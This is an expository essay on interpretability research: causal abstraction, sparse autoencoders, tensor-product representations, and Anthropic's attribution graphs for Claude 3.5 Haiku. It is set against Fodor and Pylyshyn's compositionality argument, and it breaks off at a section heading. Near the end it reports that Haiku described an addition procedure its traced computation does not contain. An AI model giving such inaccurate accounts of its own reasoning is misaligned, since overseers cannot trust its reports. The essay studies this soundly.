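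The addition task shows roughly how such a translation can let a network pass the test without adding a and b. Suppose the network has memorised all 1,000 sums of three digits and has a different hidden state for each. The translation labels every state with the values of a + b, c and a for its input. To set a + b to 9 during the run on 1 + 2 + 3, the translation puts the network into the state labelled 9, 3 and 1, which belongs to 1 + 8 + 3. The network then outputs 12 and passes, although all the addition took place in the translation. If a combination of labels belongs to no input, such as a + b = 0 with a = 1, the translation can use any spare state that leads to the right output. By this standard, Evans's speaker who memorised 100 sentences would be mistaken for the one who knew 20 meanings.

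To test whether such translations can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as translations and repeated the experiment on pairs of objects. The decline in later layers disappeared, so the earlier finding that the comparisons are available only in the first layer depended on allowing only rotations. With the most complex translation, even an untrained network scored above 80 per cent. Geiger and colleagues had seen a weaker version of this in 2023, when rotations gave them some control over untrained networks whose hidden layers were far larger than their inputs.

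The results for language models were more extreme. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Untrained Pythia models of every size matched it perfectly, although they couldn't do the task at all. In the largest, with 410 million weights, the complex translation scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

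Sutter's theorem raises an old problem in the philosophy of mind again. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that on a naive definition, nearly every physical object implements nearly every computation, because we can label its successive states as the states of any program. Chalmers and others replied that a real implementation must also have the right parts and behave correctly in circumstances that don't arise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that the theorem is stronger than the older arguments because this reply doesn't refute it. Interchange interventions test those other circumstances, and an unrestricted translation passes every such test.

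If nearly every network implements a classical program, the claim in Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma that a successful network "merely implements" one is true but trivial. The claim has content only if they restrict how the program's symbols may correspond to the network's states.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the strange translations describe genuine implementations, but deny that every implementation explains something. In their view, a good explanation should predict new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by computing "same" or "different", the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A translation that works only for the examples used to build it gives no such prediction. Sutter and colleagues found this weakness in their own translations, which failed on test sentences containing names that were not in the training sentences.

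Testing on new items is therefore the most useful remedy. Another is to allow only linear translations, although that assumes part of what researchers want to find out. A third is to report how complex a translation must be to reach a given accuracy, but nobody has a principled rule for weighing complexity against accuracy. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds three partial safeguards: giving each variable a separate part of the system, penalising translations that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once.

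The theorem weakens the evidence from some experiments more than others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied an entire vector from one run to another, and Li and Webb added and subtracted plain averages. Neither procedure uses a translation trained to produce the desired answers, so the procedures could have done little of the computation attributed to the model.

### When a linear translation misleads

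Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear translations can create false variables too. Until then, a cautious researcher could still rely on them, as had been the case for a year. Suppose a model's hidden state has one number, g, for the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and another, n, for the verb. The model writes "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive, and never uses g to choose the verb. Both subjects are singular, so their states (g, n) are (−1, −1) and (1, −1).

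We can now define two new coordinates, z₁ = g and z₂ = n − g, so that n = z₁ + z₂. The man's coordinates are (−1, 0) and the woman's are (1, −2). Inserting the woman's z₁ into the run for the man gives (1, 0), which means g = 1 and n = 1, and the model outputs "are". The verb changes because z₁ is computed from g alone, but changing z₁ while z₂ stays fixed also changes n, which is unrelated to g. The intervention therefore wrongly suggests that the model chooses plural verbs for women.

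Sutter and colleagues found such a false link between gender and verb number in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions. Their second example is more worrying because, unlike the first, it concerns a plausible hypothesis about how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11, so there is a 1 to carry. If a researcher replaces this carry with "nothing to carry" from 18 + 11, the answer should change to 81. The same kind of linear map produced this change in many cases. But deleting the two dimensions it had found reduced accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1. The model apparently adds without this supposed carry variable, although other components may have compensated for the deletion.

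Examining the geometry can help detect the problem. When the researchers looked for a genuine variable, the agreement in number between subjects and verbs, the direction that separated the sentences also changed the verb. In the two false cases, the two directions were at right angles. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with the related danger that an intervention may put the network into a state it never reaches by itself.

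### Which of the five tests do these experiments answer?

The interventions mostly address the editing test, which checks whether changing one part has the effect that the symbolic description predicts. The strongest successes are the flipped roles in Li and Webb's models and the redirected answers in *Mixing Mechanisms*, because neither depended on a trained translation. Both count against eliminativism. The carry variable passed the editing test even though it is not a part that the model uses, so an edit found by training needs a further check.

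Evidence from new pairings favours real variables in some models. Yang and colleagues used arbitrary tokens, and Li and Webb reversed the roles that words had in training. Models trained with a large vocabulary handled the reversal, but those trained on 100 words, each with a fixed role, failed. There is also some evidence for stability, since the early heads in Llama3-70B produced similar outputs for the same role when the words differed. Readout is less exact, because models confuse neighbouring tags and neighbouring positions.

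None of these experiments carries out the leftover test, because an interchange intervention replaces one part of a state and keeps the rest, including whatever the symbolic description omits. But the retrieval formula does identify one departure from exact symbols that affects ordinary answers. A program that always fetched the item from the right position would make the wrong predictions for the middle of a 20-item list, and it would not explain why the model also uses words and pointers. This would be true even if limited memory caused the blurring of positions, as an implementationalist could argue.

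## What learned features capture and what they leave out

In the experiments on GPT-OSS and on variables inside networks, researchers proposed the parts and then tested for them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead learn thousands of directions from a model's activations without any labels, and researchers then try to work out what each direction represents. This can turn up parts that nobody thought to propose. But the resulting list of active features doesn't record which word is the subject and which is the object.

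### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small separate network that takes in an activation vector x and tries to reproduce it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder turns x into a longer list of numbers, f, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each number in f is the strength of one latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds the results, plus a constant. The copy x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis. GPT-2-small's vectors have 768 numbers, and Leask and colleagues studied dictionaries for it with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

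Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty S(f) grows with the number or strength of the active latents, and λ sets its weight. Some versions instead keep only the k strongest latents. Without a constraint of this kind, a dictionary this large could reconstruct x in many uninformative ways.

Suppose a model represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a blue square is (1, 1). An SAE that has learned these two directions activates both latents at strength 1 and reconstructs the vector exactly.

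Researchers usually use "feature" to mean an interpretable property of the input that the model computes. A latent is a candidate feature, and people or another language model interpret it by reading the texts that activate it and describing what those texts have in common. The training objective only rewards accurate reconstruction of x, regardless of what the model does with x afterwards, so testing whether the model uses a feature requires interventions.

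### Composition and superposition

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah thinks that the term "distributed representation" covers two different ideas. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, explains them with codes for coloured shapes that he borrows from a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, for example, a network could use any of these:

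| Code | Units needed | A blue square |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per combination | 16 | One unit is on |
| One unit per colour and one per shape | 8 | "Blue" and "square" are on |
| An arbitrary pattern per combination | 4 | A pattern such as 1, 0, 1, 1 |

The eight-unit code uses composition, so colour and shape vary independently, and a later unit that learns to respond to blue squares through the "blue" unit will also respond to blue circles. The four-unit code uses as much superposition as possible. This makes it very compact, but the pattern for a blue circle needn't resemble the one for a blue square, and in general no weighted sum of the four units can pick out everything blue.

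Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. Four on-off units can represent four properties that combine freely, or 16 unrelated items one at a time, but not 16 properties that combine freely. People often credit distributed codes with both generalising to new cases and storing more features than there are units. In Olah's view, the first comes from composition and the second from superposition, so a network that gains more of one loses some of the other. It can have some of both if only a few features are ever active together, because the combinations that never occur leave room for other features. SAEs are meant for this situation.

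The debate Fodor and Pylyshyn started in 1988 was about composition. When they said a pattern over a thousand units can be as atomic as a single unit, they were describing something like the four-unit code. Superposition makes a representation's parts harder to find, but it doesn't determine whether the representation has parts.

Composition in Olah's sense falls short of what Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. If a picture contains a red circle and a blue square, the eight-unit code switches on "red", "circle", "blue" and "square", and it would do the same for a red square and a blue circle. Olah notes that the code with one unit per combination can represent any set of coloured shapes. So even an SAE that found every composable feature in a model would identify the parts but not how they are combined.

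### Splitting, merging and absorption

An explanation by parts would be most convincing if there were one correct list of parts. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features can be split into smaller ones). Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

One reason for doubt is feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a small SAE with a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three latents instead, for letters, digits and encoded text. They also moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that the smaller ones were incomplete. Some of the added latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations, so they carried information it lacked. In GPT-2-small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, including one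 that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size.

Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that separate features had merged. The sparsity penalty encourages this. In the example of the blue square, the two latents have a total strength of 2. A single latent for "blue square", with the direction (0.71, 0.71), reproduces the same vector with a strength of 1.41. If the penalty is the total strength, merging the two latents lowers it by about 30 per cent. With three colours and three shapes, a large SAE may learn nine combinations instead of six basic features. In Olah's terms, the SAE then describes a compositional code as if it had one unit per combination.

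Leask and colleagues tested whether such latents can be broken into smaller parts by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" reconstructed each of the 49,152 directions from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein divided into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

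These results are good evidence that latents are not atomic, at least in the two models studied, but their parts are not obviously constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn regarded "unmarried" as part of the definition of "bachelor" rather than part of a thought, and "German" and "scientist" relate to "Einstein" in much the same way. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may well contain something that is not a sum of general properties.

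Another problem, absorption, affects pairs of features where one is a special case of the other. Suppose a model represents a dog by adding an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction. An SAE could activate a separate latent for each, or it could fold the "animal" direction into the dog latent and leave the animal latent off whenever the animal is a dog. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a family of SAEs that do this, reconstruction remains perfect while the sparsity penalty falls, so training favours absorption.

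An animal latent that doesn't activate on dogs is a poor constituent, because it doesn't make the same contribution everywhere. It could also mislead a researcher who switched it off and found that the model still treated dogs as animals. The researcher might conclude that the model has no general feature for animals, when the dictionary had just failed to capture it.

### How good are the dictionaries?

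Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations, how easily people or models can describe its latents, and whether editing the latents has the intended effect. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, doubt that these scores measure what they should. On artificial data with known features, three of the four types of SAE they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

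For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, they built SAEs with part of the solution fixed at random, either the directions or the pattern of activity. These did about as well as fully trained ones:

| Score | Partly random SAEs | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting properties from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

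A high score on any of these measures is therefore weak evidence that a particular feature is real. A latent that people can easily describe, and that changes the output when edited, might have come from a dictionary with random directions. The random versions' scores don't prove that trained SAEs find nothing real, since the parts left free in those versions can still adapt to the model.

The benchmarks also need testing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this with artificial data for which a perfect SAE exists. Its comparison includes that perfect SAE, 35 trained ones and three deliberately bad ones (two with random weights and one with its directions shuffled). A benchmark that doesn't distinguish the perfect SAE from the shuffled one is useless for deciding which features a model has.

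### Days of the week in a circle

SAEs represent each feature as a single direction, but some features need more than one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent features, or into features that never occur together. A place's latitude and longitude could be two separate features because they vary independently, but the coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other, because its horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions.

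Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months as circles. Two latents could span the plane of such a circle, but both would be active nearly all the time, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so an SAE is more likely to learn many latents spread around the circle. They also report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to calculate with days and months. They don't regard the circles as a complete break with linear representation, since each circle lies in a plane and the model can add that plane's contribution to the rest of the representation.

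They also thought the weekday circle was continuous, because mentioning an early or late hour shifted the vector towards the previous or next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) disagree in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama-3.1-8B, explicit clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the vector about as far as clock times did. Moving the vector along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

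The model's later layers also reacted little to small changes near each of the seven days and much more to changes in between. When Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of excerpts from web text, the vectors fell into seven clusters with nothing between them. The days therefore behave more like seven symbols than like values on a continuous scale, which suits a classical account rather well. But the arrangement of the seven directions captures that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, and someone who read only the names of the active latents would miss this.

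### Position stored as size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a code in which direction doesn't distinguish positions in a sequence. The researchers trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, repeated at least 95 per cent of new sequences correctly, but the researchers could find no separate set of dimensions for each position.

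These networks store each token at a different scale. Suppose a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), and the scales for the three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Then

a b a = 1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

b a a = 1 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (0.11, 1).

To read out "a b a", the network first produces the dominant token, a. It then receives this output as input and subtracts it, leaving (0.01, 0.1), in which b dominates. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

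They tested it by replacing one token in the stored sequence. To change the token in a given position, they added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, multiplied by a learned scale for that position. The table shows the proportion of edits that produced the right sequence, for this method and for two methods that look for linear subspaces, one for each token's position and one for each pair of neighbouring tokens.

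| Method | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A scale for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Larger networks had room to give each position its own subspace, and they did. The small networks had only 64 dimensions, and a separate direction for each of 30 symbols in each of nine positions would require 270 directions, whereas the onion representation needs only 30.

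The onion code counts against the strong linear representation hypothesis but not against explanation by parts. Each token keeps the same direction wherever it occurs, its scale records its position, and replacing one part usually changes the output as intended. In the simplified example, the code is Smolensky's sum with a single number in place of each role vector. Single numbers can't be linearly independent, so no dual vector can extract the second token directly. The network therefore has to go through the sequence in order.

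An SAE might learn good latents for a and b here but still obscure their order, because both latents would be active for "a b a" and "b a a" and only their strengths would differ. It is unclear how much this matters for language models. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, and an onion representation suits only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order. They suspect that similar codes could appear in large models, which also have to fit many features into limited space.

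### One equation behind four methods

If a network's vectors really are tensor products, the success of several popular interpretability methods should follow from that. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derive four of them from one fitted equation. It is the one that DISCOVER uses,

h = WT + b,

where T is the sum of the products of fillers and roles, written as a single column of numbers.

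Zhang and McCoy fitted it to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six numbers, and to six larger models processing sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student." The subject and object each come from a list of 77 occupations and the verb from a list of five, which gives 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 sentences. Three of the larger models are embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. The other three are language models, for which they used the full stop's vector in the last layer.

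The simplest of the four methods is the analogy, as in "king − man + woman ≈ queen". The equation predicts that

v(2 1 7) − v(3 1 0) + v(3 5 0) = v(2 5 7),

because the shared parts cancel, as they did in the lists of letters. With the vectors of the small trained networks, such sums pointed to the right sequence 99.2 per cent of the time. Zhang and McCoy could also calculate the difference between 1 and 5 in second place from the equation, without running the network on the middle two sequences, and this worked at least as well.

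Reversing the equation in three steps gives a linear probe. Here W⁺ is a matrix that undoes W as nearly as possible, u is the dual vector for a role, and F is a matrix whose rows are the word vectors.

1. Recover the tensor product: T ≈ W⁺(h − b).
2. Unbind the role: filler ≈ Tu, with T back in rows and columns.
3. Compare the result with every known word: scores = F(Tu).

Each step is linear in h, apart from the constant b, so together they amount to a single matrix of weights plus a constant, which is what a linear probe is:

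W_probe = F(uᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺, b_probe = −W_probe b,

where I is the identity matrix. In the earlier example, "John loves Mary" was (1, 1; 1, −1) and the dual vector for the agent was (½, ½). If W changes nothing and b is zero, unbinding gives (1, 0), so John scores 1 and Mary 0. The weights for "John is the agent" are ½ for both numbers in the first row of T and 0 for both in the second, which is ½, 0, ½ and 0 when T is written out column by column. A probe trained on labelled sentences might learn something similar without anyone mentioning tensor products.

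An SAE follows from the same scores. Zhang and McCoy make one latent for each word f in each role, with

strength = ReLU(f · Tu),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder weights for this latent are (W⁺)ᵀ(u ⊗ f), and the decoder is the matrix that best undoes the encoder. For "John as agent", the strength is 1 for "John loves Mary" and 0 for "Mary loves John". The three-word sentences need 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 latents.

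Inverting W is the least secure step. For the recurrent networks, W compresses the 4,096 entries of T into 256 or 512 numbers, so in general it has no exact inverse. Zhang and McCoy found that an approximate inverse works if they tune it carefully, but they say they have no principled explanation for why.

### How well the derived versions work

The probes built from the equation were mostly close to the trained ones in accuracy. For the subject of the sentence, the built probe was right 99.7 per cent of the time in Qwen3-8B, compared with 99.9 per cent for the trained probe. The gap was larger in the embedding model ModernBERT, at 89.6 per cent for the built probe and 99.3 per cent for the trained one.

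For one of the recurrent networks that reverse sequences, a trained probe identified the first number only 58.7 per cent of the time, and the built probe 57.3 per cent. Yet the network made no mistakes, and it still reversed at least 99.9 per cent of sequences correctly when its vector came from the equation. Zhang and McCoy connect this to the onion codes: a vector can have tensor-product structure that a linear probe can't fully read.

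They measured how much of the variance in the vectors each SAE's copy explains. They also measured quality, which is the chance that a latent is more active on a random sentence that has its word in its role than on one that doesn't. The equation's fit is in the second column.

| Model | Fit of the equation | Built SAE: variance | Built SAE: quality | Ordinary SAE: variance | Ordinary SAE: quality |
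|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.94 | 0.93 | 99.8% | 0.98 | 72.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 0.97 | 100.0% | 0.99 | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 99.5% | 0.98 | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.99 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 94.1% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.98 | 99.3% | 0.98 | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 99.9% | 0.99 | 97.9% |

The built SAEs explain 96 per cent of the variance on average, but this doesn't mean the theory fits better than the second column shows. The equation has to predict a vector from three words, whereas an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce and can use graded strengths to pass on information that the three words don't determine. The best measure of how much the tensor products explain in the language models is therefore 64 to 74 per cent. These experiments don't show whether the substantial remainder matters to how the models work.

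The built SAEs are higher in quality, but the researchers specified every word and role for them in advance. An ordinary SAE has to learn these during training.

For activation patching, the prompt continued with a passive sentence: "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". The correct next word is "linguist". In a second prompt, an actor sees the student instead. Ordinary patching copies activations between runs on the two prompts. Zhang and McCoy instead ran only one prompt and used the equation to calculate the change from swapping "linguist" and "actor" in the subject role. They did this separately at every layer and token position. The effects of the calculated and ordinary patches had a correlation above 0.999 in each of the three language models, and differed by about 0.001 on average. Only a few positions matter at any one layer, so many of the effects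 were probably close to zero with either method, which makes agreement easier. Even so, the calculated change also reproduced the effect of the real one at the positions that matter.

### What three fixed slots can show

The results show that the contributions of the subject, verb and object are largely additive, and that a researcher can replace one without changing the others. This is enough to explain why all four methods work, but it doesn't show that the models build "linguist as subject" from a code for "linguist" and a code for "subject".

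The difficulty is again that W can undo the binding. The equation used at least 128 numbers for each of 82 words and four numbers for each of three roles, so it could give all 159 pairs unrelated vectors. The analogies, patches and SAEs would then work just as well. Zhang and McCoy suggest that their probes point to shared word codes, because the subject and object probes use the same vectors for the words. But W⁺ would map unrelated vectors in the model to shared ones in the equation, so the probes would succeed even if the model had no shared word codes.

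They also ran a better test, fitting the equation to sentences in which seven nouns were never subjects and seven others were never objects. The equation explained 95 per cent of the variance in embeddings of sentences with these nouns in the missing roles, against 97 per cent for other sentences. This is evidence that a noun's code carries over from one role to the other. The evidence would be stronger with a test of whether the equation also gets the role right, since anything a noun contributes equally in both roles would carry over without binding. Zhang and McCoy don't report this test for the language models.

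For the recurrent networks, they withheld one number from each position and got 94 per cent of the affected sequences right on average. If the sequences were random, about 88 per cent of them contained only one withheld pair. An equation that identified the missing number, but not its position, could then put it in the only free place. By the generous baseline that McCoy and colleagues used for withheld letters, those sequences do not test binding.

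The sentences are also too simple to distinguish between several explanations. The subject is always the second word and the object always the sixth, so grammatical role can't be separated from word position. Even the patching task can be solved without representing who saw whom. Once the second sentence mentions the student, the linguist is the only occupation left, so a model with an unordered list of the two could answer correctly.

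Zhang and McCoy chose the template because they would know which words and roles to expect, so they could study how the models combine them without first having to discover them. With ordinary text, an SAE would have to discover them, and each latent could represent only part of a filler that the equation needs, or several fillers merged together.

### When order matters

The sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same features when order is ignored, so an unordered list of active features can't explain how a network reverses either of them. The same limit applies to a newer method from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary. Each direction measures how strongly an activation would lead the model, on average over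 many texts, to produce that token now or later. The J-space consists of sums of a few such directions, typically up to 25.

The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, but it had clear effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and had chosen soccer, swapping the directions for "soccer" and "rugby" made it answer "rugby". The work is therefore good evidence of concepts that a model uses, but it gives no evidence of how the model arranges them. The researchers acknowledge this limitation with the example of a readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", which shows that these concepts are present but not how the model binds them together. They think it plausible that models assign such concepts roles or combine them into relations that the lens can't detect.

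The obvious fix is to use a separate feature for each word in each position or role, and the 159 latents are features of this kind. They distinguish "the linguist will see the student" from "the student will see the linguist." For a model of one-clause sentences built from 82 words, they may even be the most convenient description.

It fails once a sentence has two clauses because, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, nothing connects each subject with its own verb and object. Labelling every latent with its clause as well would fix a two-clause sentence but require 318 latents, and each further level of structure would multiply the number again. Each combination would also have to occur often enough in the training data for an SAE to learn a latent for it.

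Even with enough latents to give each combination of word and role its own, the dictionary has no single latent for "linguist", only separate ones for "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object". A probe could still detect "linguist" by adding the two together. Olah makes the same point about a code with one unit per combination, where a probe can find "red" although the code has no feature for red.

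The directions may still encode the missing relation. If a model builds its vectors by binding, the direction for "linguist as subject" should be predictable from "linguist as object" and from other words in both roles. A meta-SAE might miss this pattern, because it breaks directions into sums of other directions, whereas binding multiplies a word by a role. Researchers could test for the pattern by fitting a tensor product to an SAE's dictionary with some word-role pairs withheld, then checking whether it predicts those pairs. This test would miss bindings that use arbitrary tags, like those *Relational Composition* describes. Researchers can recognise a tag only by tracing it to the later computation that uses it.

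## Circuits: traced computations and what they leave unexplained

An attribution graph traces features to the later computations that use them. If features are candidates for the parts in a compositional explanation, the circuits in these graphs are candidates for the operations. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from October 2024. The graphs show intermediate steps that nobody could have inferred from the model's answers. However, they leave out how attention selects the tokens to combine, and an explanation based on how parts are arranged depends heavily on that selection.

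### Building an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder copies a vector, so it can't show how the model computed it. A transcoder instead receives the same input as an MLP and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few learned directions. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones:

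a_ℓ = σ(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1,ℓ a_1 + D_2,ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is a token's vector at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's features, σ sets the weak ones to zero, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned weights. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were active per token.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's predictions gives a model that only roughly matches the original. The best replacement for an 18-layer test model produced the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was very confident. To study a single prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at the original model's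 values. The output then matches the original's exactly for that prompt, but because the error terms guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the features are the right ones.

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" switches on above 4, and receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and 0.5 from an error term. Its total input is 5.5, so it is on. Without "Texas" the total is 2.5, so the graph predicts that the feature will switch off.

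A short prompt can produce millions of such connections. A pruning algorithm keeps the features and connections that most influence the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and reduces the explained behaviour by a fifth. Researchers then group related features by hand and name each group.

Finally, Lindsey and colleagues return to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and compare the effects with the graph. They chose their groups and labels before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to tailor the explanation to the results. But the procedure holds the model's MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the agreement between features in early layers is automatic, and changes in the model's answer are better evidence.

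### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or by first identifying the state. The graph contains both a direct route and one through "Texas".

Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku produce words that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Replacements that weren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

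This partly meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's first condition, that representations have parts whose arrangement contributes to the meaning of the whole. "Texas" and "capital" make separate contributions, and "California" can replace "Texas". But the prompt is a poor test of arrangement. "Dallas", "state" and "capital" can be sensibly combined in only one way, so a model could answer from an unordered list of them. "Ann's teacher's mother" and "Ann's mother's teacher" would be a better test, because they use the same words but refer to different people.

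There is less evidence for the second condition, that operations depend on form. The form of "the capital of Texas" doesn't determine the answer "Austin", so the model must have stored that fact. The formal part of the computation is using the result of one lookup as the input to the next, and the California swap is evidence that the model does this. But an arrow in the graph only means that one feature excites another, as in Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example of an unstructured system, where a node labelled "A & B" excites a node labelled "A".

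The labels also simplify what the features respond to. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has no bearing on the question. This resembles Smolensky's coffee example, in which one symbol stood for a family of vectors that varied with context.

Prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese provide stronger evidence for separate parts. Lindsey and colleagues changed one element at a time. Replacing the "antonym" features with "synonym" features produced a synonym in each language. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat, taken from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language. They could also change the language while keeping the word and the operation. The synonym edit took effect only at about four times the features' normal strength, but this threshold was similar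 in all three languages. The operation, the word and the language therefore each make much the same contribution whatever the other two are. How the model combines them is less clear, because "antonym" seems to affect "large" partly by changing attention patterns, which the graph can't represent.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has several parallel routes. One uses rough sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, and in it a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates one for "the sum ends in 5". These two results are enough to determine the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

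When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which was still roughly the right size and ended in the same digit as 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so they caution against reading too much into such numbers.

The last-digit route comes closer than the Dallas example to an operation that depends on form. It treats 36 and 86 alike because both end in 6. However, the feature for 6 and 9 is only one entry in a table, and the model needs separate entries for other pairs of digits.

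A network can't avoid such entries by going directly from the two numbers to their sum. A single feature that adds a contribution from each number can't respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also responding to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single unit could solve the problem with the dots on a plane for the same reason. The solution is again an intermediate stage that detects particular pairs.

The pair features are also useful outside explicit sums. The one for 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 would last about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 is from 1995, since the volumes count up from 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed Haiku's prediction to 1998. One state thus contributes to many answers in the same way,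 which is the kind of common cause that Davies proposed as a test for structure.

Addition can't show whether the model keeps the two numbers in order, because 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 have the same answer. The prompt "(4 + 5) * 3" is more relevant. Its graph contains features for 4 + 5 that promote the answer 9 and also activate features for using 9 as a step towards 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour using 9 as a step. Without the brackets the answer would be 19, so comparing the graphs for the two prompts could test how the model represents the grouping.

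When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the graph contains no such procedure.

### What the graphs miss

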